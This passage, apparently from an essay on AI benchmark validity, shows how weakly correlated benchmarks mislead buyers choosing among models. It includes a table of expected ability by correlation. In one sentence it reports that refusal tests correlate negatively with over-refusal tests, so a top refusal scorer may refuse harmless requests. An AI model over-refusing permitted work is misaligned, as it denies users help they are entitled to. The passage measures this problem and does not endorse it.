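The harm from relying on the wrong benchmark depends on how well its scores correlate with what the user needs. Suppose a user picks the top scorer of ten models on a famous benchmark, but cares about an ability that has a correlation of *r* with the benchmark's scores. If the scores and the ability are both normally distributed, the chosen model's expected ability is about 1.54*r* standard deviations above the average of the ten.

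| Correlation with the ability the buyer needs | Expected ability of the chosen model, in standard deviations from the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1.54 |
| 0.9 | +1.39 |
| 0.73 | +1.12 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.42 | −0.65 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the buyer loses little by using whichever benchmark is famous. A correlation that high is plausible for general capability tests when the models differ widely. The loss is larger when the models are closely matched, because correlations are lower, or when the buyer needs a specialist model. With a correlation of zero, which is what some safety tests with the same label show, the buyer might as well choose at random. The last row uses the average correlation between refusal and over-refusal tests. A buyer who wanted a model that answers harmless requests but chose the top scorer on a refusal test could expect a worse result than from choosing at random.

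Agreement on rankings is also little help to people who need to know whether a model is good enough. If a hospital needs a model that makes fewer than one error in 100 prescriptions, rankings can't show whether any model meets that standard, because every benchmark could rank the same model first even if none of the models do.
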